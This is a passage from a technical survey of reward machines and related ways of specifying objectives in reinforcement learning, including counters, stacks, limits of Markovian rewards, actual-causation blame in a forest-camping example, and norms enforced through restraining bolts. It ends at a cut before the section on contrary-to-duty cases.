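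Bester and colleagues' experiments seem to show faster learning as well. In one gridworld, the agent has to visit A a varying number of times, then B and C, and then D as many times as it visited A. Agents with a counting automaton learned this in far fewer steps than agents with reward machines and CRM. However, the reward machine agents had a separate machine and had to learn a separate policy for each number of visits. A single larger machine could have covered all the counts up to a maximum, and CRM would then have made the same updates as the counterfactual method for counting automata. On a task that needed no counter, the two methods performed about equally.

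The advantage for the designer is clearer. In another task, the agent collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, however many letters there are. The equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum number of letters, and Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate the reward machines for their comparison.

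### Adding a stack

A counter stores how often something happened but not in what order. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. In the paper's main example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same path. Each move on the way in puts its direction on the stack. After the moves up, up and right, the stack contains "right", "up", "up" from top to bottom. The agent then has to move left, which removes "right", and down twice, which removes the rest.

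A machine with one stack can express more than a machine with one counter but less than a machine with two counters. Counters can simulate the stack by storing the path as a number in base 4, with one digit for each move. But for a path of 20 moves, that number has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Since each transition can add only a fixed amount, the number of operations needed to update it grows exponentially with the length of the path.

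The stack also has many possible contents, about 1.4 million for paths of up to ten moves. Varricchione and colleagues therefore give the policy only the top k symbols, while the reward still depends on the whole stack. With k = 1, there are only five possibilities, the four directions and an empty stack. This is enough in the maze, because the top symbol determines the next move on the way back. It may not be enough for a delivery robot whose best first stop depends on where the second one is.

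They also show that a policy restricted to the top k symbols loses nothing if all product states that differ only below those symbols have the same value and the same best actions. An agent that is still learning its environment cannot check this condition in advance, because doing so requires a model of the environment and a limit on the height of the stack.

The maze experiments show how much the restriction helps:

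| Agent | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack, policy sees the top symbol | learned | learned | learned |
| stack, policy sees everything | learned | not learned | not learned |
| counting automaton, Q-learning | learned | not learned | not learned |
| counting automaton, counterfactual updates | not learned | not learned | not learned |

Episodes also had a limit on computing time, which put the counting automata at a disadvantage because their arithmetic was slow. In a version of the letter task where the agent has to match a count rather than an order, the counting automaton with counterfactual updates did about as well as the agent that saw only the top symbol.

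In the bottle task too, the reward depends on the exact count, but the agent only has to know whether any bottles are missing. If so, it should return one, and otherwise ring the bell. The policy can therefore be much smaller than the memory needed to compute the reward. Such policies can also work on longer tasks than the agent has practised. Varricchione and colleagues used a hierarchical method to train agents on four deliveries, and the agents eventually learned to complete eight.

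*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a specification language that can store values from events. One specification requires an agent that has moved north some distance to move south the same distance next. The designer does not have to list the distances, but the resulting machine may have infinitely many states.

### A fair lottery

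Counters and stacks let a machine record more about each run, but the agent still maximises its expected return, which is an average over possible runs. Suppose there is one coffee left and two office workers, Ana and Ben, both want it. The designer wants the agent to choose between them with equal probability. If the return is r₁ when Ana gets the coffee and r₂ when Ben does, a coin flip has an expected return of

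(r₁ + r₂)/2,

which is never higher than the larger of r₁ and r₂. If the two returns differ, the best policy always serves the same worker. If they are equal, the coin flip is optimal, but so is always serving Ana. More memory might change r₁ and r₂, but it can't make their average larger than both.

Fairness here cannot be judged from a single run, because a run in which Ana wins a fair flip can have the same labels as a run in which the agent always favours her. Taking turns does show up in the labels, so a machine with two states can reward it. Serving Ana earns 1 in one state, serving Ben earns 1 in the other, and the machine changes state after each coffee. A machine could also reward an even split over ten coffees, but this would not make the agent choose at random, because strict alternation would satisfy it.

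The designer can get a lottery by making the coin toss part of the environment. If somebody else tosses a coin and the events include "heads" and "tails", the machine can reward serving Ana after heads and Ben after tails. An agent that follows the coin then always earns 1, while one that always serves Ana earns 1 only half the time.

Averaging also rules out some demands for equal treatment. Suppose each episode contains one request, which is equally likely to come from Ana or Ben, and the designer wants the agent to serve either both workers or neither. If J is the expected return of a policy, then

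J(serve both) + J(serve neither) = J(serve only Ana) + J(serve only Ben),

because each side contains the same four outcomes with the same weights. The two equal policies therefore cannot both rank above the two unequal ones. If both workers made requests in the same episode, a machine could store the agent's first response and compare it with the second.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

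Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove related limits for three classes of tasks. They require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not only to make the right one optimal, because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markovian reward would suffice for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

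**Several objectives.** Suppose one reward counts Ana's coffees and another counts Ben's. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on both only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of the two expected returns. This is a version of Harsanyi's theorem from 1955, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Apart from degenerate cases, it excludes strict priorities, minimum thresholds and concern for whoever is worst off. For ten coffees, the policies might compare as follows:

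| Policy | Ana's expected coffees | Ben's expected coffees | Smaller number | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always serve Ana | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10w₁ |
| always serve Ben | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10w₂ |
| one coin flip decides who gets all ten | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5w₁ + 5w₂ |

A designer who wants to maximise the smaller of the two expected numbers prefers the coin flip to serving either worker alone, but no choice of weights ranks the coin flip above both.

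A reward machine can help if the designer cares about the worse-off worker in each run. It can count both workers' coffees, up to a maximum, and give a reward of 1 whenever the smaller count rises. Taking turns then earns an undiscounted return of 5, while the coin flip earns 0 because one worker always ends up with nothing.

**Risk.** Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises expected return prefers the gamble, which averages 5.5. A cautious designer might want the agent to maximise the square root or logarithm of the return instead, so that additional reward counts for less and less, but no Markovian reward function can express either objective when the discount factor is at least 0.5. With such a discount factor, if two Markovian reward functions rank all trajectories in the same order, one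 return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The square root and logarithm preserve the order but do not have this form.

Memory does help here if the numbers are coffees delivered and there is no discounting, because a reward machine can count the coffees and give √n − √(n − 1) for the nth one. The rewards are 1, 0.41, 0.32 and so on, and after n coffees they add up to √n. The reliable policy then has an expected return of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble ½√11 ≈ 1.66, so the agent prefers the reliable policy. The designer needs a separate machine state for each count.

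A modal task depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward function is equivalent to such a task, but that no single reward function works in all environments unless the modal condition makes no real difference to the ranking of policies.

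Suppose an agent walks into a room and stays there. In one building the door remains open, and in another it locks behind the agent. If the agent never tries the door, both runs can have the same labels, although it could have returned in only one of them. A longer memory would not help, because the history does not show whether the door locked. A designer who knows the building can add an event "no way back", and one machine state is then enough. But someone has to work out for each cell whether the agent can return. Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped in advance.

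They also explain why a designer might want modal tasks. If a simulator underestimates some risks, an agent that only avoids unsafe states in training may still enter one after deployment. An agent that also avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one has a safety margin.

### Comparison with other ways of stating objectives

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective, called formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines can express Markovian rewards, and arbitrary functions from whole trajectories to numbers can express reward machines. Four other formalisms are incomparable with reward machines, which means that each can produce rankings the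 other cannot:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking that reward machines cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| linear temporal logic | probability that an infinite run satisfies a formula | reaching the goal eventually, however long it takes |
| limit average reward | average reward per step in the long run | earning 1 per step eventually, however late this starts |
| regularised reinforcement learning | expected return with a term for the policy's action probabilities | choosing at random is better than any fixed choice |
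| outer nonlinear rewards | a function of the expected return | an outcome should have a probability of at least 0.5, and more is no better |

Designers can translate LTLf formulas, which describe finite runs, into reward machines, but reward machines with discounting cannot express some temporal logic objectives over infinite runs. Suppose a policy moves to the goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise waits. On an infinite run, it reaches the goal with probability 1 for every ε above 0, and with probability 0 for ε = 0. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.53 for ε = 0.1, 0.09 for ε = 0.01 and 0.01 for ε = 0.001. Subramani and colleagues prove that a small change in the policy can only change a reward machine's score by a small amount, so no reward machine can reproduce the jump in probability at ε = 0.

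Outer nonlinear rewards can produce the ranking in the last row because they apply their function after averaging over runs. A function of each trajectory is applied before averaging, so it can encourage an outcome only by giving it a higher value, which makes a higher probability of that outcome always better. Subramani and colleagues also adapt a proof from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* about an "exclusive or" ranking, which resembles the demand to serve both workers or neither.

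In their comparison, Subramani and colleagues rank only policies that depend on the environment state alone, which excludes policies that also use the machine state, such as the one the coffee task requires. They say that many, but not all, of their results carry over to policies that depend on history. Their reward machines also read complete transitions, so a machine that reads only a few coarse events can express less than their comparison suggests.

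Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms in their ordering is tractable in general. One of them uses an arbitrary function to combine several expected returns, and it requires |S| × |A| × |S| separate reward functions to reach its full expressive power. For an office with 108 cells and four actions, that is 46,656 reward functions.

### Approximation and other optimisers

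One reply to these results is that the reward doesn't have to express the whole objective. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. They also sketch, but do not test, a method that would handle any smooth function of several expected returns by adjusting the policy in the direction that increases the function.

Regularisation can produce the coffee lottery. If serving Ana and serving Ben have equal returns, a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the choice is, makes a fair coin flip the only optimal policy. If Ana sits closer, so that serving her returns 0.1 more, the optimal policy serves her 52% of the time with a bonus weight of 1 and 73% of the time with a weight of 0.1. The designer would have to equalise the returns to make the lottery exactly fair.

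Approximating the objective with an ordinary reward can lead to a larger loss. In the earlier example of two routes to the office, with γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.81 but breaks a decoration 10% of the time, and the safe route is worth 0.39. If the designer allows breakage in at most 5% of runs, the best policy takes each route half the time, for a value of 0.60. A penalty for breakage can't single out this policy. With a penalty below about 4.7, the short route is optimal but violates the constraint. With a higher penalty, the safe route is optimal, and the agent loses 0.21 compared with the best permitted policy. When the penalty makes the two routes equal, every mixture is optimal, including those that break too many decorations. An algorithm that handles the constraint directly can find the half-and-half policy. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the loss from such approximations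 can be in general.

Another reply is that some of these objectives are unreasonable. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any preferences between lotteries that satisfy four axioms of rationality amount to maximising an expected utility. Someone who prefers a fair flip to either of its outcomes violates the independence axiom. Subramani and colleagues ask whether the objectives or the axioms are at fault. A defender of the lottery can answer that the outcomes were described too coarsely, because losing a fair draw is different from being passed over. With that distinction, the preference can satisfy the axioms, and a reward machine can express it if the draw appears among the events, as the coin toss did.

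A designer can also combine reward machines with a different optimiser. For example, one machine could count deliveries and another detect breakages, while a constrained algorithm trades them off. The machines still provide the events and the memory. But a nonlinear function of expected returns generally can't be written as a sum of per-step rewards, so the Q-learning update no longer applies directly, and therefore neither does CRM.

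## The forest camping example and penalising only the harm an agent causes

We usually blame an agent for what it caused, which its total reward may not reflect. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) gives the example of Albert, who is camping in a dry forest. He gets a reward of 10 for camping at a safe spot, or 20 for camping at an unsafe spot that is easier to reach. A campfire at the unsafe spot burns down the forest, and a burnt forest gives a reward of −100. However, a pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does.

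| Albert's choice | Total without the pyromaniac | Total with the pyromaniac |
|---|---|---|
| does not camp | 0 | −100 |
| camps safely | 10 | −90 |
| camps unsafely | −80 | −80 |

With the pyromaniac, every choice includes the −100, so it no longer affects which choice is best. An agent that maximises reward therefore camps unsafely. Herlau argues that Albert would still deserve blame for this, because his campfire would be a cause of the forest burning down. Herlau proposes that an agent is to blame for the outcomes it causes and no others, but does not claim that this covers all of morality.

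### When an action is an actual cause

The method uses a structural causal model with three main variables:

- A is 0 if the agent does not camp, 1 if it camps safely and 2 if it camps unsafely.
- P is 1 if the pyromaniac sets the forest alight, and 0 otherwise.
- F is 1 if the forest burns down. Its equation is F = 1 if A = 2 or P = 1, and F = 0 otherwise.

Two exogenous variables determine the values of A and P. An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The simplest test is whether the outcome would not have happened without the event. If Albert and the pyromaniac both light fires, neither fire passes this test, because the other would have burned down the forest anyway.

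Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a definition that handles such cases. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

- *Occurrence.* The event and the outcome both happened.
- *Dependence.* Under some contingency, which sets some of the other variables to chosen values, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
- *Sufficiency.* Under the same contingency, the outcome still happens if X keeps its actual value, even if any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values.
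- *Minimality.* No smaller part of X = x meets the other conditions.

If both fires are lit, the contingency P = 0 shows that A = 2 is a cause, because without the pyromaniac the forest burns if Albert camps unsafely and survives if he camps safely. By the same reasoning, P = 1 is also a cause. Safe camping is not a cause, because it fails the sufficiency condition under P = 0, where the forest survives, and the dependence condition under P = 1, where the forest burns whatever Albert does. Herlau uses an earlier version of the definition, from 2001, which has a slightly weaker sufficiency condition but gives the same results here.

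Albert is not to blame on some accounts of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts causal accounts, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, with counterfactual accounts, on which it harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. Albert's unsafe camping harms nobody on a counterfactual account, because the forest burns anyway. *CARGO* (2026), which trains cooperating self-driving cars, defines an agent's responsibility as the risk it could have avoided by acting more safely. If the pyromaniac is certain to burn down the forest, Albert has no responsibility for the fire by this measure either.

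### From an episode to a penalty

The causal model describes a single occasion, while a reinforcement learning episode has many steps. Herlau connects them as follows:

1. Each exogenous variable starts at a default value, which is 0 here.
2. At every step, a function of the environment state can give the variable a new value. The first value other than the default stays until the episode ends.
3. At the end, the equations give the values of A, P and F.
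4. If the forest has burned down, a program finds all the actual causes.
5. For each cause, the program computes the agent's blame B, a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is −100 times the largest of these numbers, and the agent receives it as part of its final reward.

The agent keeps its 10 or 20 for camping and learns with ordinary Q-learning.

The rule in step 2 gives the method a memory like that of a reward machine. A has three possible values and P has two, so six machine states could store them. The rule also creates a loophole, but only if the agent can camp more than once per episode. The agent could camp safely first, which fixes A at 1, and then light an unsafe fire. The model would compute F = 0 although the forest had burned down, and the agent would receive no penalty.

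### Blame as hastening an event

An actual cause may be outside the agent's control, as the pyromaniac's fire is. Measuring control by comparing the probability of P = 1 under different policies can mislead, because the episode ends when the forest burns. If the agent burns it down first, the pyromaniac never gets to act, so the agent appears able to prevent the pyromaniac's fire by lighting its own.

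Herlau therefore measures time instead of probability. Let T(s, a) be the expected number of steps until the cause occurs if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's blame for the cause is

B = 1 − T(s, a) / T⁺(s),

where T⁺ is the longest delay the agent could have achieved. At the first step, T⁺ is the largest T(s, a′) over all actions a′. After that, it is either the previous T⁺ minus 1 or the largest T(s, a′) in the new state, whichever is greater.

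Suppose the agent could delay an event for T⁺ = 100 steps, but a reckless action brings it forward to 10 steps from now. Its blame is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. If it then behaves perfectly, the event is 9 steps away at the next step and T⁺ is 99, so its blame is still about 0.91. If it instead undoes the damage and the event is 100 steps away again, its blame falls to 0. Herlau wanted blame to fall in this case so that a habitually reckless driver would not incur blame for an accident on a day of careful driving.

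The agent learns T much as it learns Q-values, by updating each estimate from the estimate for the next state. When an episode ends before the cause has occurred, there is no next state, so the agent assumes that the cause would have taken another 10 steps. The pyromaniac also takes roughly 10 steps on average in the experiment. Under the update rule, a much longer assumed time would make burning the forest first look like a good way to delay the pyromaniac, and an agent that camped safely could then receive blame for P = 1. Herlau reports that the method was robust to different choices but does not list them.

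The formula can also penalise an agent for failing to prevent an outcome. Suppose the agent could call a ranger who would keep the pyromaniac away for 100 steps. If it camps safely but doesn't call, the pyromaniac strikes after about 10 steps, and the agent's blame for P = 1 is 0.9, although it did not start the fire. This conflicts with the principle that agents are not to blame for outcomes they did not cause. The camping example has no action that keeps the pyromaniac away, so the formula is consistent with the principle there.

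Halpern and Pearl argue that hastening cannot be the basic test of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Her throw is a cause of Joe being unable to drink from the bottle on Tuesday night, but it did not hasten this, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle by then anyway. This objection does not apply directly to Herlau's method, which identifies the causes first and uses hastening only to measure the agent's control over them.

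The formula also covers only one agent. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses how to attribute responsibility to several agents with different capabilities, and how agents might weigh that responsibility against their expected rewards.

### The experiment

In the experiment, the pyromaniac strikes with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent's actions always work in one setting and work 70% of the time in the other. The results fit only this reading of the 70% figure, although the paper describes it as the chance that an action has no effect. Herlau trained 50 agents with the method and 50 with ordinary Q-learning, and tested each on 100 episodes. The returns in the table use the original rewards, so an agent that camps safely scores about −90.

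| | Actions always work | Actions work 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Return with Q-learning | −80.00 | −82.29 |
| Return with the causal method | −90.01 | −90.64 |
| Blame for the pyromaniac's fire | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Blame for the unsafe campfire | 0.989 | 0.741 |

The agents trained with the causal method learned to camp safely, and the Q-learning agents learned to burn down the forest. The returns are slightly below −90 and −80 because the pyromaniac sometimes starts a fire before the agent has camped.

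When actions always work, these blame factors give a modified return of 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 for safe camping and 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 for unsafe camping. Before the penalty, the return for unsafe camping is 10 higher, so safe camping is better whenever the blame for the unsafe campfire is more than 0.1 higher than the blame for the pyromaniac's fire. The method could therefore estimate blame quite inaccurately and still produce the right policy in this example.

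The experiment hardly tests the definition of actual cause. The episode ends at the first fire, so unless both fires start in the same step, P is still 0 when the agent burns down the forest. Changing A from 2 to 1 would then have saved the forest, so the simple but-for test identifies the cause. The case in which both fires are lit, which motivated the more complicated definition, almost never occurs.

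### What the designer has to supply

The method assumes that a designer has already specified how environment states set the exogenous variables. Herlau defends this by comparing it to reward machines, where it is often natural to say which coarse-grained variables a state corresponds to. Exogenous variables are also meant to represent the outside factors, such as motives and chance events, that determine the rest of a causal model. The designer doesn't need to know what a policy will lead to, because the agent learns that.

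The comparison is convincing for the map from states to variables. Detecting an unsafe campfire is an ordinary job for a labelling function and can go wrong in the same ways. But the designer also has to write the causal graph and its equations by hand, and these require a different kind of knowledge. The judgement that unsafe camping is a cause depends on the forest surviving when A = 1 and P = 0. The agent never observes this, because the pyromaniac always burns down the forest in the end. No amount of training data from this environment could show whether the equation is right. (In *CARGO*, a program infers the causal graph instead.)

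The causal model also does not represent the order of events. Suppose the episode continued after the pyromaniac burned down the forest, and Albert then lit a campfire at the unsafe spot. The equation for F would make A = 2 a cause of a fire that was already over.

The example of Suzy and Billy has the same problem if the model records only who threw a rock. Halpern and Pearl solve it by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. In the forest, a designer could add a variable H for "the campfire burns down the forest", which is 1 only if A = 2 and the pyromaniac has not already burned it down. If the pyromaniac came first, the actual value of H is 0. The contingency P = 0 then fails the sufficiency condition, because returning H to 0 would leave the forest standing, so Albert's campfire is not a cause. This equation assumes that the pyromaniac came first, so a general model also has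 to represent the order of events.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use another camper to show why dates can be necessary. He goes camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he leaves a campfire unattended and burns down the forest. With C for camping and a single variable F for fire, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Separate variables for the two months solve the problem:

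C = 1 − F_May and F_June = C × (1 − F_May).

If an agent checks whether the forest is still standing before it camps, a model with only one fire variable would contain the same loop. The designer might need a separate variable for every time step.

### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the world determines which equations are correct once somebody has chosen the variables, but the choice of variables is partly subjective. Judgements about actual causes are therefore partly subjective too.

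They also depend on the definition. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter version, in which a contingency may hold other variables only at their actual values. If both fires are lit, this rules out the contingency P = 0, so the two fires together are a cause and each one is only part of a cause. The choice of definition therefore determines whether unsafe camping counts as a cause by itself in this case, although Herlau calls the practical differences between definitions minute.

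Adding one variable can clear Albert under any of these definitions. Let N be 1 if A = 2 and P = 0, and let F be 1 if P = 1 or N = 1. The forest burns for the same combinations of A and P as before, but if both fires are lit, only the pyromaniac's fire is now a cause. The contingency P = 0 no longer makes Albert's fire a cause, because returning N to its actual value of 0 would leave the forest standing. The agent's penalty would fall from almost 100 to almost 0.

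Halpern gives this construction for a forest with lightning and an arsonist, and considers it an advantage because the variables express what the modeller cares about. But when the verdict determines an agent's reward, a designer can excuse the agent by adding one variable, without changing when the forest burns. Halpern had already shown in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) that adding more variables can reverse a verdict again and again, without limit, even if each new model preserves all the relations between the old variables.

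One way to limit this is to consider only contingencies that are at least as normal as what actually happened. If it is also abnormal for the new variables to deviate from their equations, adding variables can turn a single event from a cause into a non-cause, but never back. Halpern acknowledges that this is a strong assumption.

The designer must also decide what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock list several standards, including what happens most often and what is morally acceptable. Blaming Albert when both fires are lit requires imagining that the pyromaniac does nothing. Doing nothing is more normal than arson by a moral standard, but it may be less normal by a statistical standard if the pyromaniac always lights a fire in that forest, and Albert might then escape blame.

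### The same verdict from a reward machine

An ordinary reward machine can also make the agent camp safely. This one uses the events "safe camp", "unsafe fire lit" and "forest burns", and assumes that the agent camps at most once and that an unsafe fire takes at least one step to spread:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, not camped | safe camp | u₁ | 10 |
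| u₀, not camped | unsafe fire lit | u₂ | 20 |
| u₀ or u₁ | forest burns | end | 0 |
| u₂, unsafe fire lit | forest burns | end | −100 |

Without discounting, the agent earns 0 for not camping, 10 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely. These numbers are close to the modified returns in Herlau's experiment, and the best policy is the same. The machine doesn't need a causal graph, a definition of actual cause or an estimate of blame.

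It produces this result only because its designer has already judged who is responsible. The last two rows give different rewards for the same event, "forest burns", depending on whether the agent has lit an unsafe fire. A designer who held that Albert does no harm if the forest would have burned anyway could write 0 in the last row, and the formalism would allow it. An event such as "the agent's fire burned down the forest" would build in the judgement even more directly. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar variable for the bottle, with one value for "shattered as a result of Suzy's rock", and say that it "borders on cheating".

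A causal model also contains causal judgements, but the designer makes them in the equations, and the verdicts about actual causes then follow from a general definition. This makes it easier to see what a critic would have to dispute. It also saves work when there are many possible causes, but saves very little with only two fires. A program could work out the actual causes for all six combinations of A and P in advance and write the results into a reward machine.

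The learned blame factor is harder to reproduce, because it depends on time estimates that change during training. Suppose the agent could leave matches lying around, and the pyromaniac then started a fire after 5 steps instead of 10. The causal method could learn to assign a blame of 0.5 for this, while the machine above would give no penalty unless the designer had included an event for the matches. An experiment with such an action would better test what the causal method adds.

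### From a duty to rescue to a duty to prevent

*Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025) uses actual causes to derive new rules for an agent rather than to penalise it. A causal normative model is a structural causal model with a set of actions and a set of rules. Each rule names an event that is a reason for an action, although other reasons may outweigh it.

In the main example, a dam above a village shows signs of weakness. The model has three variables:

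- W is 1 if the dam shows signs of weakness.
- B is 1 if the dam bursts, which happens if W = 1 and an exogenous variable U, which stands for other factors, is also 1.
- D is 1 if the villagers are in danger, which happens if B = 1.

The designer supplies the rule "if D = 1, rescue the villagers". An agent with only this rule would wait for the dam to burst. Muskalla gives three conditions that together are enough to derive the further rule "if W = 1, reinforce the dam":

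| Condition | In the dam example | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event is an actual cause of the later one | if U = 1, then D = 1 with the weakness and D = 0 without it | acting on a weakness that will not lead to a burst |
| The new action prevents the later event | D = 0 if the agent reinforces the dam | going fishing because the dam is weak |
| The original action is meant to end the later event | the villagers are out of danger after the rescue | keeping children away from roads because cars should slow down near them |

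The derivation depends on the "and" in the equation for B. If the dam burst whenever W = 1 or U = 1, it would burst even without the weakness when U = 1. The weakness would then not be an actual cause, and no duty to reinforce the dam would follow.

Muskalla uses the stricter 2015 definition of actual cause, which gives a different result from Herlau's method when both forest fires are lit. Suppose the agent has the rule "if the forest burns, put out the fire". The conditions do not give it a duty to put out an unsafe campfire before it spreads, because the campfire is not a cause by itself and putting it out would not save the forest. Herlau's method would still penalise the agent for lighting it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the agent might have such a duty for another reason.

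The two approaches agree more closely if the agent has camped safely and can call a ranger to stop the pyromaniac. The pyromaniac's presence is then a cause of the fire, calling the ranger would prevent the fire, and putting it out would end it. Under the conditions, the agent therefore has a duty to call the ranger, and the blame formula penalises the agent if it does not.

The paper has no experiments, and its models are deterministic. To apply the conditions, an agent needs the correct equations as well as the causal graph, and it has to know that the dam will burst unless it acts. A real dam with signs of weakness might hold for years, but Muskalla leaves uncertain outcomes to future work.

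## Railway right of way, contrary-to-duty rules and norms as reward machines

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits behaviour under stated conditions. Reward machines work best for norms of coordination, such as right of way, where everyone can agree on what triggers the rule, what it requires and by when. Alechina and Logan concentrate on these norms. They take a rule that people already follow and write it as a reward machine, separate from the agent's own task. A right-of-way rule does not depend on where a train is going, so every train can learn independently from the same machine.

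### Two trains on one track

Alechina and Logan write such a norm as a conditional obligation (cond, φ, d), where each part is a combination of events. The obligation comes into force at a step where cond is true. The agent satisfies it by bringing about φ before the deadline d, and otherwise violates it. They express the obligation in a fragment of temporal logic and translate the formula into a machine. A simple machine for one obligation needs only two states, with a penalty p for each violation:

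| Machine state | Events | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, not in force | cond | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀, not in force | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, in force | φ, but not d | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, in force | d | u₀ | −p |
| u₁, in force | neither φ nor d | u₁ | 0 |

The main example is Flatland, a railway simulation in which trains move along tracks connected by switches and try to reach their destinations quickly. If two trains enter the same stretch of track from opposite ends, they get stuck in a conflict. The norm is that when a conflict lies ahead, one of the trains should turn onto another track that still leads to its destination before the conflict starts. Here cond is "conflict ahead", φ is "one train has turned off" and d is the start of the conflict.

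The railway machine has four states and three events. D occurs when the train detects a future conflict, ∗ when it gets stuck in one, and T when it reaches its target. None of these events records a turn, so a machine that reads only them can reward or penalise a train only for the outcome. It can penalise ∗ after D, but it cannot distinguish a train that turned off from one that carried on because the other train turned.

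The norm requires one train to turn but doesn't specify which. Suppose a train loses 3 units of reward for a detour and each train loses 100 in a conflict. Each train then does best to turn only if the other carries on. Two trains that learn separately might settle on either one turning. If they face mirror-image situations and follow the same deterministic policy, they will both turn or both get stuck. A proper right-of-way rule needs another event, such as "the other train has priority".

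*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes events of this kind. For each pair of trains in Flatland, a proposition records whether one has yielded to the other as required. In the default test, two trains meet on a single track in a 7 × 3 grid and have 12 steps to resolve the situation. The safety formula for each train is G ¬deadlocked.

Alechina and Logan present their railway machine in a tutorial and report no experiments with it. The experimental evidence that agents can learn norms from automata comes from a closely related technique, the restraining bolt.

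### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) named the technique after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The agent learns its task from its own description of the world, and an authority attaches a "bolt", a list of LTLf formulas with a reward for each. These formulas can use different features of the world from the agent's. For example, a hospital could attach rules based on its own sensors to another company's delivery robot. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general circumstances, the agent can learn to conform to the bolt as far as possible while pursuing its own goals.

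The bolt has the same form as the lists that Camacho and colleagues translate into reward machines, except that its rewards are added to those of a separate task.

The method works less well for conditional norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a short account by two researchers in the field, gives the rule "if pedestrians are at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A car rewarded at every step where the rule holds is therefore rewarded whenever no pedestrians are at a crossing, and it can collect more reward by taking longer to arrive.

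Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work out a case where no reward avoids this problem. A merchant crosses a map to a market and earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The norm forbids it to take wood from trees, and it receives a bonus r at each step where it complies. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, under attack by bandits. With γ = 0.9, three of its policies have these values:

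| Policy | Value from the task | Value from the bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| fights, takes only ore to the market | 75.4 | 6.51r |
| fights, takes ore and wood to the market | 143.0 | 5.86r |
| stays and tries to escape until the episode ends | −10.3 | 7.94r |

The first policy is better than the second only if r is above 103.1, and better than the third only if r is below 60.0. So no bonus makes the merchant both obey the norm and do its job.

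This calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one bonus by taking wood. If the automaton stayed in a failed state after the first violation, the merchant would lose all later bonuses too, and any r above 22.0 would make obedience better than theft. But once r exceeds 21.6, the merchant gains by making one more futile attempt to escape before it sets off, so trading promptly and honestly is still never optimal.

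### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues solve this with normative restraining bolts, which replace the rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. They took the idea from Alan Ross Anderson, a logician who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction. Each norm has a formula that becomes true when the agent violates it:

| Obligation | Violation formula |
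|---|---|
| do α whenever β | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
| after β, keep α true until the deadline δ | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| after β, achieve α before the deadline δ | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The last row covers the railway norm. On a finite run, the formula is false if the episode ends before the deadline, so an agent that can end the episode early can avoid the penalty.

The merchant now gains nothing by delaying, because a step without a violation earns 0. The penalty for taking wood must still exceed 103.1 to make the merchant obey, but it no longer has an upper limit.

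A violation formula, like the formula for coffee delivery, stays true once it becomes true. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation to penalise later ones separately. They also include the agent's action in the label, because many norms forbid an action regardless of the state it leads to.

### A contrary-to-duty case

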